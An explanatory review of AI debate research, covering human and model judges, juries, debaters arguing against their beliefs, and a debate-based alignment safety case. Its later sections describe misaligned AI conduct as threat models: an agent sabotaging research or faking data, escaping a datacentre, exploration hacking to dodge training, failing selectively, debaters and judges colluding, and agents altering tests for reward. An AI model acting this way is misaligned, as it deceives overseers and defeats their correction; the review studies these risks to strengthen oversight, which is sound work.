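The gain from debate is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). It probably isn't explained by an unlucky start alone, because people who were just guessing again would have switched away from right answers about as often as they corrected wrong ones. Consultants also changed many people's minds, but toward both right and wrong answers. They raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without making people more accurate.

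The evidence that debate helped is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy. The two groups' final accuracies differ by nine points, which chance could easily produce in groups this small, although their changes from before to after differ more clearly. Many people were still mistaken after debate. Among those who began with the false general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20 to 44 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

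To keep the two sides from drifting towards the same position, Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently with the general statement behind its answer. This rule probably made the false side easier to beat. In the supersonic debate, the dishonest debater had to argue that the government could not ban something that didn't functionally exist, and its opponent could simply mention that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. A dishonest debater free to choose its own lies would admit that Concorde existed and mislead the judge about American policy instead.

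In another version, people read a debate about one specific question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after it, close to the 57.6 percent for ordinary debate. Partly for this reason, Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. The experiment doesn't establish this, because 58.4 percent is not significantly better than guessing and the uncertainty interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −15 to +13 points.

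### Claims about COVID-19

People tend to have stronger opinions about COVID-19 than about mirror molecules. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant. It could cite web pages, including misinformation, that the judges could not open, so this experiment had an information gap.

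| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

With 448 sessions per protocol, debate's overall ten-point lead in final accuracy is statistically significant. Most of that lead comes from people with mainstream views, whom consultants often talked out of correct answers. Among sceptics, the lead was 4.7 points and not significant.

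Judges who faced a consultant changed their answer 75 percent of the time when it correctly disagreed with them, compared with 51 percent when it wrongly disagreed. True claims were easier to argue for even without an opponent, but judges still abandoned a correct answer about half the time when the consultant argued against it.

The study is a weaker test of prior beliefs than it appears. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics were almost as accurate as people with mainstream views, so their general opinions evidently had little influence on how they judged these particular claims. The gap was much larger among Carro's participants. Before the debate, 62 percent of those with the true general belief answered the specific question correctly, compared with 20 percent of those with the false one.

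Rahman and colleagues also ran the consultancy sessions first, then chose 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. They started the debates with only slightly higher accuracy, but they had more practice and were probably better at weighing arguments. Some of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore come from these differences between participants.

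The same study tested model judges. GPT-4o was 69.8 percent accurate after debates, about the same as people. When Rahman and colleagues gave it the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, its accuracy rose to 77.3 percent, or 78.5 percent if the debaters were given those details too. They take this as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced AI systems. But GPT-4o was judging copies of itself, so the judge and debaters differed only in their access to sources. The study used only model judges for climate claims. Of the 184 claims, 146 were true, so a judge that called every claim true would have been right 79 percent of the time.

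### Model judges that already know the answers

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgments from models. Many came from judges with no assigned beliefs, which chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The table gives the results for the five commercial models, again with counts worked out from percentages. Each debate appears twice, with the order of the arguments reversed:

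| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 is statistically significant; the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 has a *p*-value of 0.068. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by a similar amount, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent. Carro and colleagues tested consultancy with no other model judge, so their finding that debate did no better than consultancy for models is based on this one model.

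High starting accuracy left little room for improvement. Gemini 3 Flash could have gained at most seven points, and it gained three. GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected 43 to 63 percent of their mistakes, compared with 35 percent for the human judges, although the counts are small. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Limited room for improvement cannot explain Claude Sonnet 4's result, however, because it changed more than three times as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

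These judges were also probably not much weaker than the debaters. Opus 4.5 ranks above them on general benchmarks, but Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is narrow for commercial models. The questions test knowledge of published facts, which the judges had probably seen in training. Carro and colleagues did not report how often Opus 4.5 could identify the true statement on its own, so readers cannot check whether the debaters had the advantage over the judges that Elasky and colleagues think debate needs.

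Three small open models were clearly weaker, and all of them were less accurate after a debate, though only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, was significant. The order of the arguments mattered more than their content. Llama-3.1-8B was right 74 percent of the time before the debate. Afterward, it was right 83 percent of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42 percent when it came second.

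To create judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues told models to answer as someone who held either the true or the false general belief. This lowered average starting accuracy to about 50 percent. Debate then raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.1 for GPT-4o, both significant gains, but made little overall difference to the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards whichever belief they had been assigned. When that belief was false, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7 to 5.6 percent.

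These results provide little evidence about whether debate can correct a sincere mistake. The prompt told judges to take the assigned belief into account and ignore their general knowledge, but also allowed them to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the argument.

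### Judging in groups

If individual judges have different biases, a group might be harder to fool. Voudouris and colleagues suggested juries as a defence against judge hacking, and Carro and colleagues tested several kinds. In majority voting, each judge decides alone and the most common answer wins. Weighted voting gives more influence to judges who report more confidence. In deliberation, judges discuss the debate before giving their final answers, and in one version they must agree.

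For people, the voting results come from a new analysis of existing data. Carro and colleagues assembled 72 groups of three participants who had read the same debate but never met. In the human deliberations, two to four people talked online for between three and ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. In the mixed version, one person joined two models that argued for opposite statements. The model panels in this table each had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, split two against one:

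| Judges | Method | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | None held |
| People | Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | None held |
| People | Deliberation | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person, two models | Deliberation (person's answers) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Models | Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | None held |
| Models | Weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | None held |
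| Models | Deliberation | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Models | Deliberation, agreement required | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

Both voting methods produced significant gains for people, but part of the increase comes from the arithmetic of voting. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When individual accuracy rises 15 points, from 45 to 60 percent, the group's accuracy therefore rises 22 points, from 42.5 to 64.8 percent. The 216 people in Carro's groups gained about 13 points individually, while the groups gained 19. The final majority votes were also no more accurate than individuals in the deliberation experiment were before they had talked to anyone.

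Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy after the debate, though it raised their confidence. Requiring the model panels to agree significantly reduced their accuracy, partly because Carro and colleagues counted the 4 percent of panels that failed to agree as wrong. Increasing panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy under any method they tried.

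Carro and colleagues built mixed panels from five commercial models and gave each judge a different demographic profile. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in the seven-judge mixed panels but lowered it slightly in panels of seven identical models. Because both the models and the profiles varied, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

In the uniform panels, false answers may also have been more persuasive in discussion. In panels of three, judges in the minority who held the true general belief gave up a right answer 25.8 percent of the time, while those in the minority who held the false belief gave up a wrong answer 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the difference is not statistically significant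 after correction for the number of tests, and it reversed in the mixed panels. It may also have arisen only because the models followed the prompt more closely when the assigned belief was false. In addition, the original conjecture relies on an incentive to find flaws in another's argument, and the judges in these discussions had no such incentive.

### Debaters that argue against their own beliefs

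Most experiments count a debater as lying when it defends the answer marked wrong in the answer key. But a debater that mistakenly believes a false answer might defend it as effectively as an honest debater defends a true one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether a model argues better for a position it believes, using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no agreed answer.

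The researchers began with 300 questions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. This procedure measures whether a model answers consistently, which they acknowledge is a fairly weak test of belief.

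Each pair of models debated every question for three rounds, with about 200 words a turn, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winner. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides against each opponent. The experimenters calculated an overall Elo rating for each model, and separate ratings for debates in which it argued for and against its belief. The overall ratings were 111 for o3, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four models had higher ratings in debate and won more often in consultancy when they argued for what they believed.

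Carro and colleagues conclude that this supports the conjecture about lying, but a simpler explanation is that the models tended to believe the position that was easier to defend. Many of the dilemmas are one-sided, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to release a guilty defendant. If the debaters and Haiku all favour the same answer, whoever argues for it has an advantage, whether or not they are sincere. Haiku did tend to choose the same position regardless of who defended it. In the simultaneous debates, it judged each question 24 times and picked its more common answer 84.5 percent of the time on average.

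Having each model argue both sides makes the overall ratings fair, but it doesn't remove this problem when comparing a model's debates for and against its belief. A better test would use questions on which the debaters disagree. The experimenters could then adjust for general skill and compare two models defending the same position, only one of which believes it.

In some debates and consultancies, Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side after describing a judge likely to disagree with it. For example, a model that had put duty ahead of revenge might be told that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. All four models argued against their earlier beliefs much more often when given such a description. This is a problem for open consultancy, because if a judge's prejudices are obvious, agreeing with them may be easier than arguing for the truth. The results might differ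 for factual questions, where a consultant could use evidence to change the judge's mind.

**Better arguments against their own beliefs.** The study's other main result, by contrast, was that GPT-5-chat more often preferred models' arguments against their own beliefs for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (*p* < 0.0001 for each). It compared individual arguments that the same model had written for and against its belief on the same question, without being told which was which. It was slightly more likely to rate the argument for the model's belief as the less aggressive one.

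Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as research on people has found, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI systems. The contradiction may instead arise because Haiku was deciding which position was right, while GPT-5-chat was grading the writing. A model with the less popular side of a dilemma has to work harder to make a case, and may produce a better argument that still fails to convince the judge. The lack of an opponent seems a less likely explanation. A false argument may read well until someone answers it, but models were also more persuasive when they argued for their beliefs in consultancy, where nobody answered them.

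## How safety cases use debate

Most of the experiments so far measured whether debate improves a judge's verdicts or a proposer's answers. A developer also has to decide whether a system is safe enough for a particular job, and a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that it is. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries. By May 2025, several AI companies had committed to writing safety cases, or similar documents, for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds.

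Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument might look like for a system trained by debate. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, was the first author of the 2018 debate proposal. They call their argument a sketch because many details are hypothetical and some of the evidence doesn't exist yet. In earlier sketches, researchers argued that a system lacked a dangerous ability, or that outside controls would contain it. Buhl and colleagues instead assume that the system could do serious harm and try to show that it won't. They say the argument is not strong with current techniques and is mainly useful for identifying the missing evidence.

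### An AI researcher in an offline datacentre

In the sketch, an AI company uses a system slightly better than people at AI research. One copy, the oracle, discusses ideas with staff but cannot run code, and the company monitors its conversations. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, such as how a program that operates a computer should store what it has already seen. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours, with free use of the machines, and returns something like a research paper, which would replace a week or two of human work. Staff then reset the datacentre.

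The danger is that the agent has goals of its own and sabotages the research, for example by faking data. Buhl and colleagues name two other threats, malicious code hidden in the output and an escape from the datacentre, but analyse only sabotage. The oracle would need a separate argument because it could manipulate or blackmail staff. The company would also have to show that the two copies could not secretly cooperate. The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements, where people are more likely to be biased.

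### From accurate verdicts to an honest system

As the training experiments showed, even a poor judge can push a system the right way. A safety case needs more than a push in the right direction. It needs an upper limit on how often the trained system is wrong, and a reason to think that the remaining errors won't matter. Buhl and colleagues divide this into four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better with any other strategy.
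2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the company is using the system, its error rate stays below a second, higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first two claims form what UK AISI, in a post about its research agenda, calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a system will have some property if training has enough resources, such as good human data, time and network capacity. The developer also needs separate evidence that the real training run came close enough to those conditions. Buhl and colleagues would add tests of the system's behaviour and studies of its internal workings, so that the case wouldn't rest on one argument.

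These safety cases define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts against the system as much as a lie. This standard is demanding, since the best proposers trained by debate at Google DeepMind still got about a quarter of the competition problems wrong, and lack of skill alone can cause that many errors. UK AISI's agenda lists a better formal definition of honesty as an open problem, partly because a weaker requirement might be easier to meet.

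### Whether training finds the best strategy

The first claim is that a suitable pair of debaters exists with realistic computing power, that training has converged, and that the result is close to the best either debater could do.

A proof would support the first part. For the second, the developer could check that further training brings little extra reward and that the outputs look reasonable. The third is much harder to support. Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence, that computers can efficiently solve games of this general type when all the strategies fit in a table, but a language model's strategies do not. Later experiments are not encouraging either. Guan and Hou's small models barely learned to play prover-estimator debate, and accuracy in the DeepMind runs levelled off below what training on the true answers achieved, for reasons the researchers could not identify.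 A flat reward curve therefore shows that training has stopped making progress, but not that it has found the best strategy.

Buhl and colleagues think the most likely cause of failure is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. Suppose a critic knows of a flaw and would win the debate 90 percent of the time by pointing it out, but always raises a weaker objection that wins 30 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces, so if the critic never mentions the real flaw, its win rate stays near 30 percent and training appears to have converged.

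An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the debaters are not passing up much reward in this way. With one, a developer wouldn't have to define or detect scheming, only show that no much better strategy remains untried. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. One idea is to draw many outputs from a trusted model and keep the best, which sets a minimum for how good an output the debater should be able to find. Another is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the proposer was probably already playing well. But a critic that was also holding back would produce the same result, so this test would need a way to force the critic to try its strongest attacks. Buhl and colleagues expect a solution to require methods that examine the model's internal workings. UK AISI also wants researchers to train models to hold back deliberately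 and then test safeguards on those models.

Long hidden reasoning probably makes the problem worse. A model could find a strong objection, work out how training would respond to it, and choose a weaker one before writing anything for the judge. The developer, unlike the judge and the opponent, can read the reasoning, but this helps only if the model writes its real reasons there.

A commenter on the version of the sketch that UK AISI posted online argued that an exploration guarantee covering every case would be nearly as hard to achieve as aligning the system in the first place, although partial solutions for less capable systems seemed quite feasible. Suppose the system has a password that people can check but would never guess. Random exploration won't produce it, so the guarantee requires some way to make the system reveal any information it has that people could verify. The commenter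 also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, which would leave the developer unsure when they were good enough.

In the discussion of the agenda, a member of the institute's team said that the work had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the alignment problem, and that this was encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable. That does not answer the objection about passwords. A precisely stated problem can still be extremely hard, and the sketch's guarantee would probably have to be limited to less capable systems.

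### Whether the best strategy is honest

The second claim is about the rules of the debate. The developer can't check the system's answers against the truth, since debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. If each claim had ten possible replies and the debate ran for six levels, M would need a million rulings, whereas a real debate follows one branch and needs one ruling. The developer has to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true even after the small disturbances that imperfect training introduces.

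Debate and M could disagree about an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. M would eventually reach the flaw because it examines every branch, but a debate that follows one branch will usually miss it. UK AISI accepts that theory therefore predicts debate will not produce even approximately honest systems unless the protocol is repaired. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for the repair. The proof for that protocol was unpublished when the sketch appeared, and the published proof applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in their parts.

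Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank. They regard instability as a limit on the system's usefulness rather than a danger, since an unstable question should lead to no answer. The loss of usefulness could be large, though, because most real arguments will have at least one unstable point, according to UK AISI's agenda. For instance, a debater might restate the question before presenting several pieces of evidence, and a mistake in the restatement would ruin everything that follows. The institute hopes to prove that ruling out deliberate mistakes requires less stability than ruling out all mistakes. Reasoning models make the problem harder because they can write longer arguments, with more places where a single error could overturn the conclusion.

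Some knowledge that comes from experience may also be impossible to set out as a chain of argument, a limitation that doubly-efficient debate shares. Conversely, a debater could make a bad argument look sound by changing what a word means between subclaims. For example, the debater could call a method "reliable" in one subclaim because the method rarely crashes, then use "reliable" in another to mean that its results are true. A judge who saw only one of these subclaims would find nothing wrong with it. Cross-examination can catch such shifts in meaning, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent check.

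**Human input.** In the sketch, the judge is a model that imitates human judgement and rules only on the last subclaim of a debate. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the debaters would learn to exploit systematic ones. The developer therefore has to limit both the systematic mistakes people make and the differences between the model and the people it imitates. The model might also deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in cooperation with the debaters.

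Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates on questions with known answers. But success in mathematics might not carry over to other subjects, and nobody has established how small the systematic error would have to be. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Later experiments support that expectation. A fixed model judge at DeepMind came to accept solutions that included praise for their own quality, and people who had read a debate about an unfamiliar technology were right only 58 percent of the time. But those judges ruled on a whole answer or debate, not on one small subclaim. A more direct test would measure how often people misjudge final subclaims that debaters have chosen in order to win.

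One commenter worried that debaters would push judges, real or simulated, into questions unlike any they had considered before. People tend to approach such questions through slow philosophical reflection, and can become attached to bad ideas along the way. A team member proposed protocols that report uncertainty when questions differ too much from those people usually get right. The team member compared this to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at high speeds but safe to use if people know the range over which experiments have confirmed it. The commenter doubted that anyone could draw such a boundary in philosophy, where an adversary would look for questions just outside it. The team member conceded that the method would limit what people could learn from the system, which would be acceptable only if they could manage without the excluded answers.

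Another commenter asked why anyone would need debate if human input were reliable enough. The reply was that a judge may be able to evaluate a criticism they could never have found, and that ruling on one small subclaim takes less time and skill than assessing a whole answer. The second reason has good theoretical support. The first is less secure, because DeepMind's separately trained critic learned to recognise wrong solutions but improved only slowly at convincing the judge that they were wrong.

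### Keeping the error rate down during use

An agent that behaves well in training might behave differently once people rely on it, either because the questions have changed or because it was only pretending to be honest. The third claim relies on continued training to address this. Debates assess every action the agent takes, such as whether it is the right next step, and the company updates the agent after every *k* actions using the same rewards as in the original training.

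The company checks the finished paper more strictly. It trains another version of the model to debate whether the paper contains false claims, holds several debates, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If a false paper had a 20 percent chance of passing each debate and the debates were independent, its chance of passing five would be about 1 in 3,100. A sound paper with a 95 percent chance of passing each debate would pass all five 77 percent of the time. But the debates are unlikely to be independent. If a false paper passes one debate because of a mistake the judge always makes, it will pass the other four for the same reason.

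To support this claim, the developer would have to show that updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model. The agent must also be unable to interfere with the training, even though it can freely use the machines in the datacentre where the training runs. Buhl and colleagues leave open what should count as one action, which could be a line of code or a whole experiment. The choice matters because a debate about each line might miss harm that appears only when the lines run together.

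### How many errors the setting can tolerate

The fourth claim depends on what the researcher Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. If the worst decision wastes an hour of research and training updates the model every 50 decisions, the company can lose at most 50 hours before the first correction. But if a single decision causes a catastrophe, later training cannot undo it.

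Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, as if a highly competent schemer had chosen it. They then compare the number of errors in one run with *Z*, the number of bad actions that successful sabotage would require. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions and the agent has a 0.1 percent chance of a bad action each time. It will make one on average. If the errors are independent, the risk depends almost entirely on *Z*:

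| Bad actions needed for serious harm | Chance in one run |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million |
| 1 | about 63% |

The error rate per action would have to be about one in a billion to bring the second figure down to one in a million. No debate experiment has come close to an error rate of even 0.1 percent.

The calculation in the first row depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Over 100 such runs, an error rate of 0.1 percent allows 100 bad actions. An agent that could choose when to fail might behave perfectly in 99 runs and commit all 100 in the remaining one, ten times as many as it needs. UK AISI notes in its agenda that learning theory usually treats failures as random, while a sufficiently advanced model might control them. Continued training would interrupt such an attack only if the debates detected the bad actions. The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors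 within each run, which is harder to establish than a limit on the average.

Small errors also add up over time. Let *L* be the most that one decision could cost and *T* the number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, would be at most roughly proportional to

*Lk*√*T* + *L*ε′*T*.

The first term measures the errors made while learning from corrections, and the second measures the errors that the training reward never corrects. If *T* rises from 10,000 to a million, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold, so in a long deployment the quality of the reward matters more than the speed of the updates.

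Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from continuing its sabotage from one run to the next. However, the agent might interfere with the reset, or its copies might act in similar ways because they are the same model, even without communicating. The agent could also write papers that contain no false statements but all mislead slightly in the same direction.

A sceptical commenter thought the debaters and the simulated judge would eventually persuade someone to let them out. UK AISI conceded that the low-stakes argument is the weakest part of the sketch, particularly because the company might not keep to the planned set-up. The team had used that argument as a stopgap so they could concentrate on the other claims. They still expected a period in which outside controls could deal with escape attempts and debate would help catch subtler sabotage.

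In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition and the third fails because corrections come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating several candidate actions before the agent carries one out, though they say this would only partly solve the problem. They think the low-stakes version could still be valuable if early systems used it to do alignment research for later, more dangerous ones. Sabotage of that research would be especially harmful. A false result might weaken the safeguards on the next system, so a paper could have very high stakes even if every action that went into it seemed minor.

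### The institute's research agenda

UK AISI uses the gaps in the sketch to decide what research to do and fund. It plans to turn each gap into a question that a specialist could work on without knowing the whole argument. For example, a complexity theorist might look for a protocol that needs less stability, while a cognitive scientist might study the mistakes people make as judges.

Several of the agenda's questions are empirical, including whether obfuscated arguments arise in debates between AI systems and whether small changes to a debate's inputs change its result. The agenda also includes a proposal for a stress test in which one team trains a model to have harmful goals and another, without knowing what the first team did, applies debate training to see how much of the harmful behaviour remains. This test would be considerably harder than the DeepMind runs in which a prompt told the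 debaters to mislead the judge, because training would have to remove a goal rather than override an instruction.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, and criticises alignment researchers for mostly using them to justify a system after development. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because it specifies the training method in advance and continues to check the system during use. But it starts from a favoured technique and sets out what would make it sufficient. An engineer who started from the hazards would have to give malicious code, escape and manipulation by the oracle as much attention as sabotage, and might conclude that debate is the wrong tool for some of them.

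### Current models as judges of the next generation

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind want debate to serve a narrower purpose by keeping training rewards accurate on tasks that a program cannot fully check. They do not claim that this would show a system to be safe. A coding agent might learn to earn reward by altering the tests its code has to pass. If training repeatedly reinforces such tricks, the agent could learn more generally that any means are acceptable. The critic is meant to point out the trick before the judge rewards it. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to reduce misalignment mainly in this way, more than through training on special datasets about honesty or deception.

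The two groups also give people different roles. Both expect a model to judge the debates, but in the sketch that model imitates human judgement, and the developer must show that it does so accurately. In DeepMind's plan, the current generation of models judges the next, while people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong. This approach is much more practical for very long tasks, but it depends heavily on the audits. On tasks without an answer key, an auditor may be no better than the judge at recognising a convincing mistake.

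Kenton and colleagues suspect that a strong enough learner will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. If so, a simulated human judge would be as vulnerable as any other model. A UK AISI team member suggested that the simulated judge could also keep learning during use. This might help, but the judge would need fresh human verdicts to learn from.

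The sketch and DeepMind's researchers also differ on the critic's honesty. In the sketch, both debaters should be honest at equilibrium. DeepMind's researchers compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, since they keep only the proposer's first answer. A lying critic would undermine a safety case that relied on what both debaters say while the system is in use.

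The sharpest disagreement is over collusion. If the proposer and critic agreed to hide a flaw, neither would point it out to the judge. Buhl and colleagues want the safety case to rule this out. A critic that conceals a flaw gives up the reward for revealing it, so an exploration guarantee should expose the agreement. Kenton and colleagues instead assume that the models are not misaligned enough to collude when debate training begins, and rely on competition for reward to keep them that way. If the models might already be misaligned, they warn, the debaters could easily cooperate to fool the judge.

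DeepMind's assumption is reasonable for a first generation of models, and it allows training to go ahead without a guarantee that nobody knows how to provide. It becomes harder to defend as the process repeats, because each generation has to be trustworthy enough to judge the next. The debaters and the judge might also collude, a risk the UK AISI team admits the sketch hardly addresses. A team member thought that exploration guarantees could in principle deal with this too, and that the judge could be a much less capable model, perhaps one incapable of exploration hacking. But if each new model becomes the next judge, developers can rely less and less on the judge being too weak to collude.
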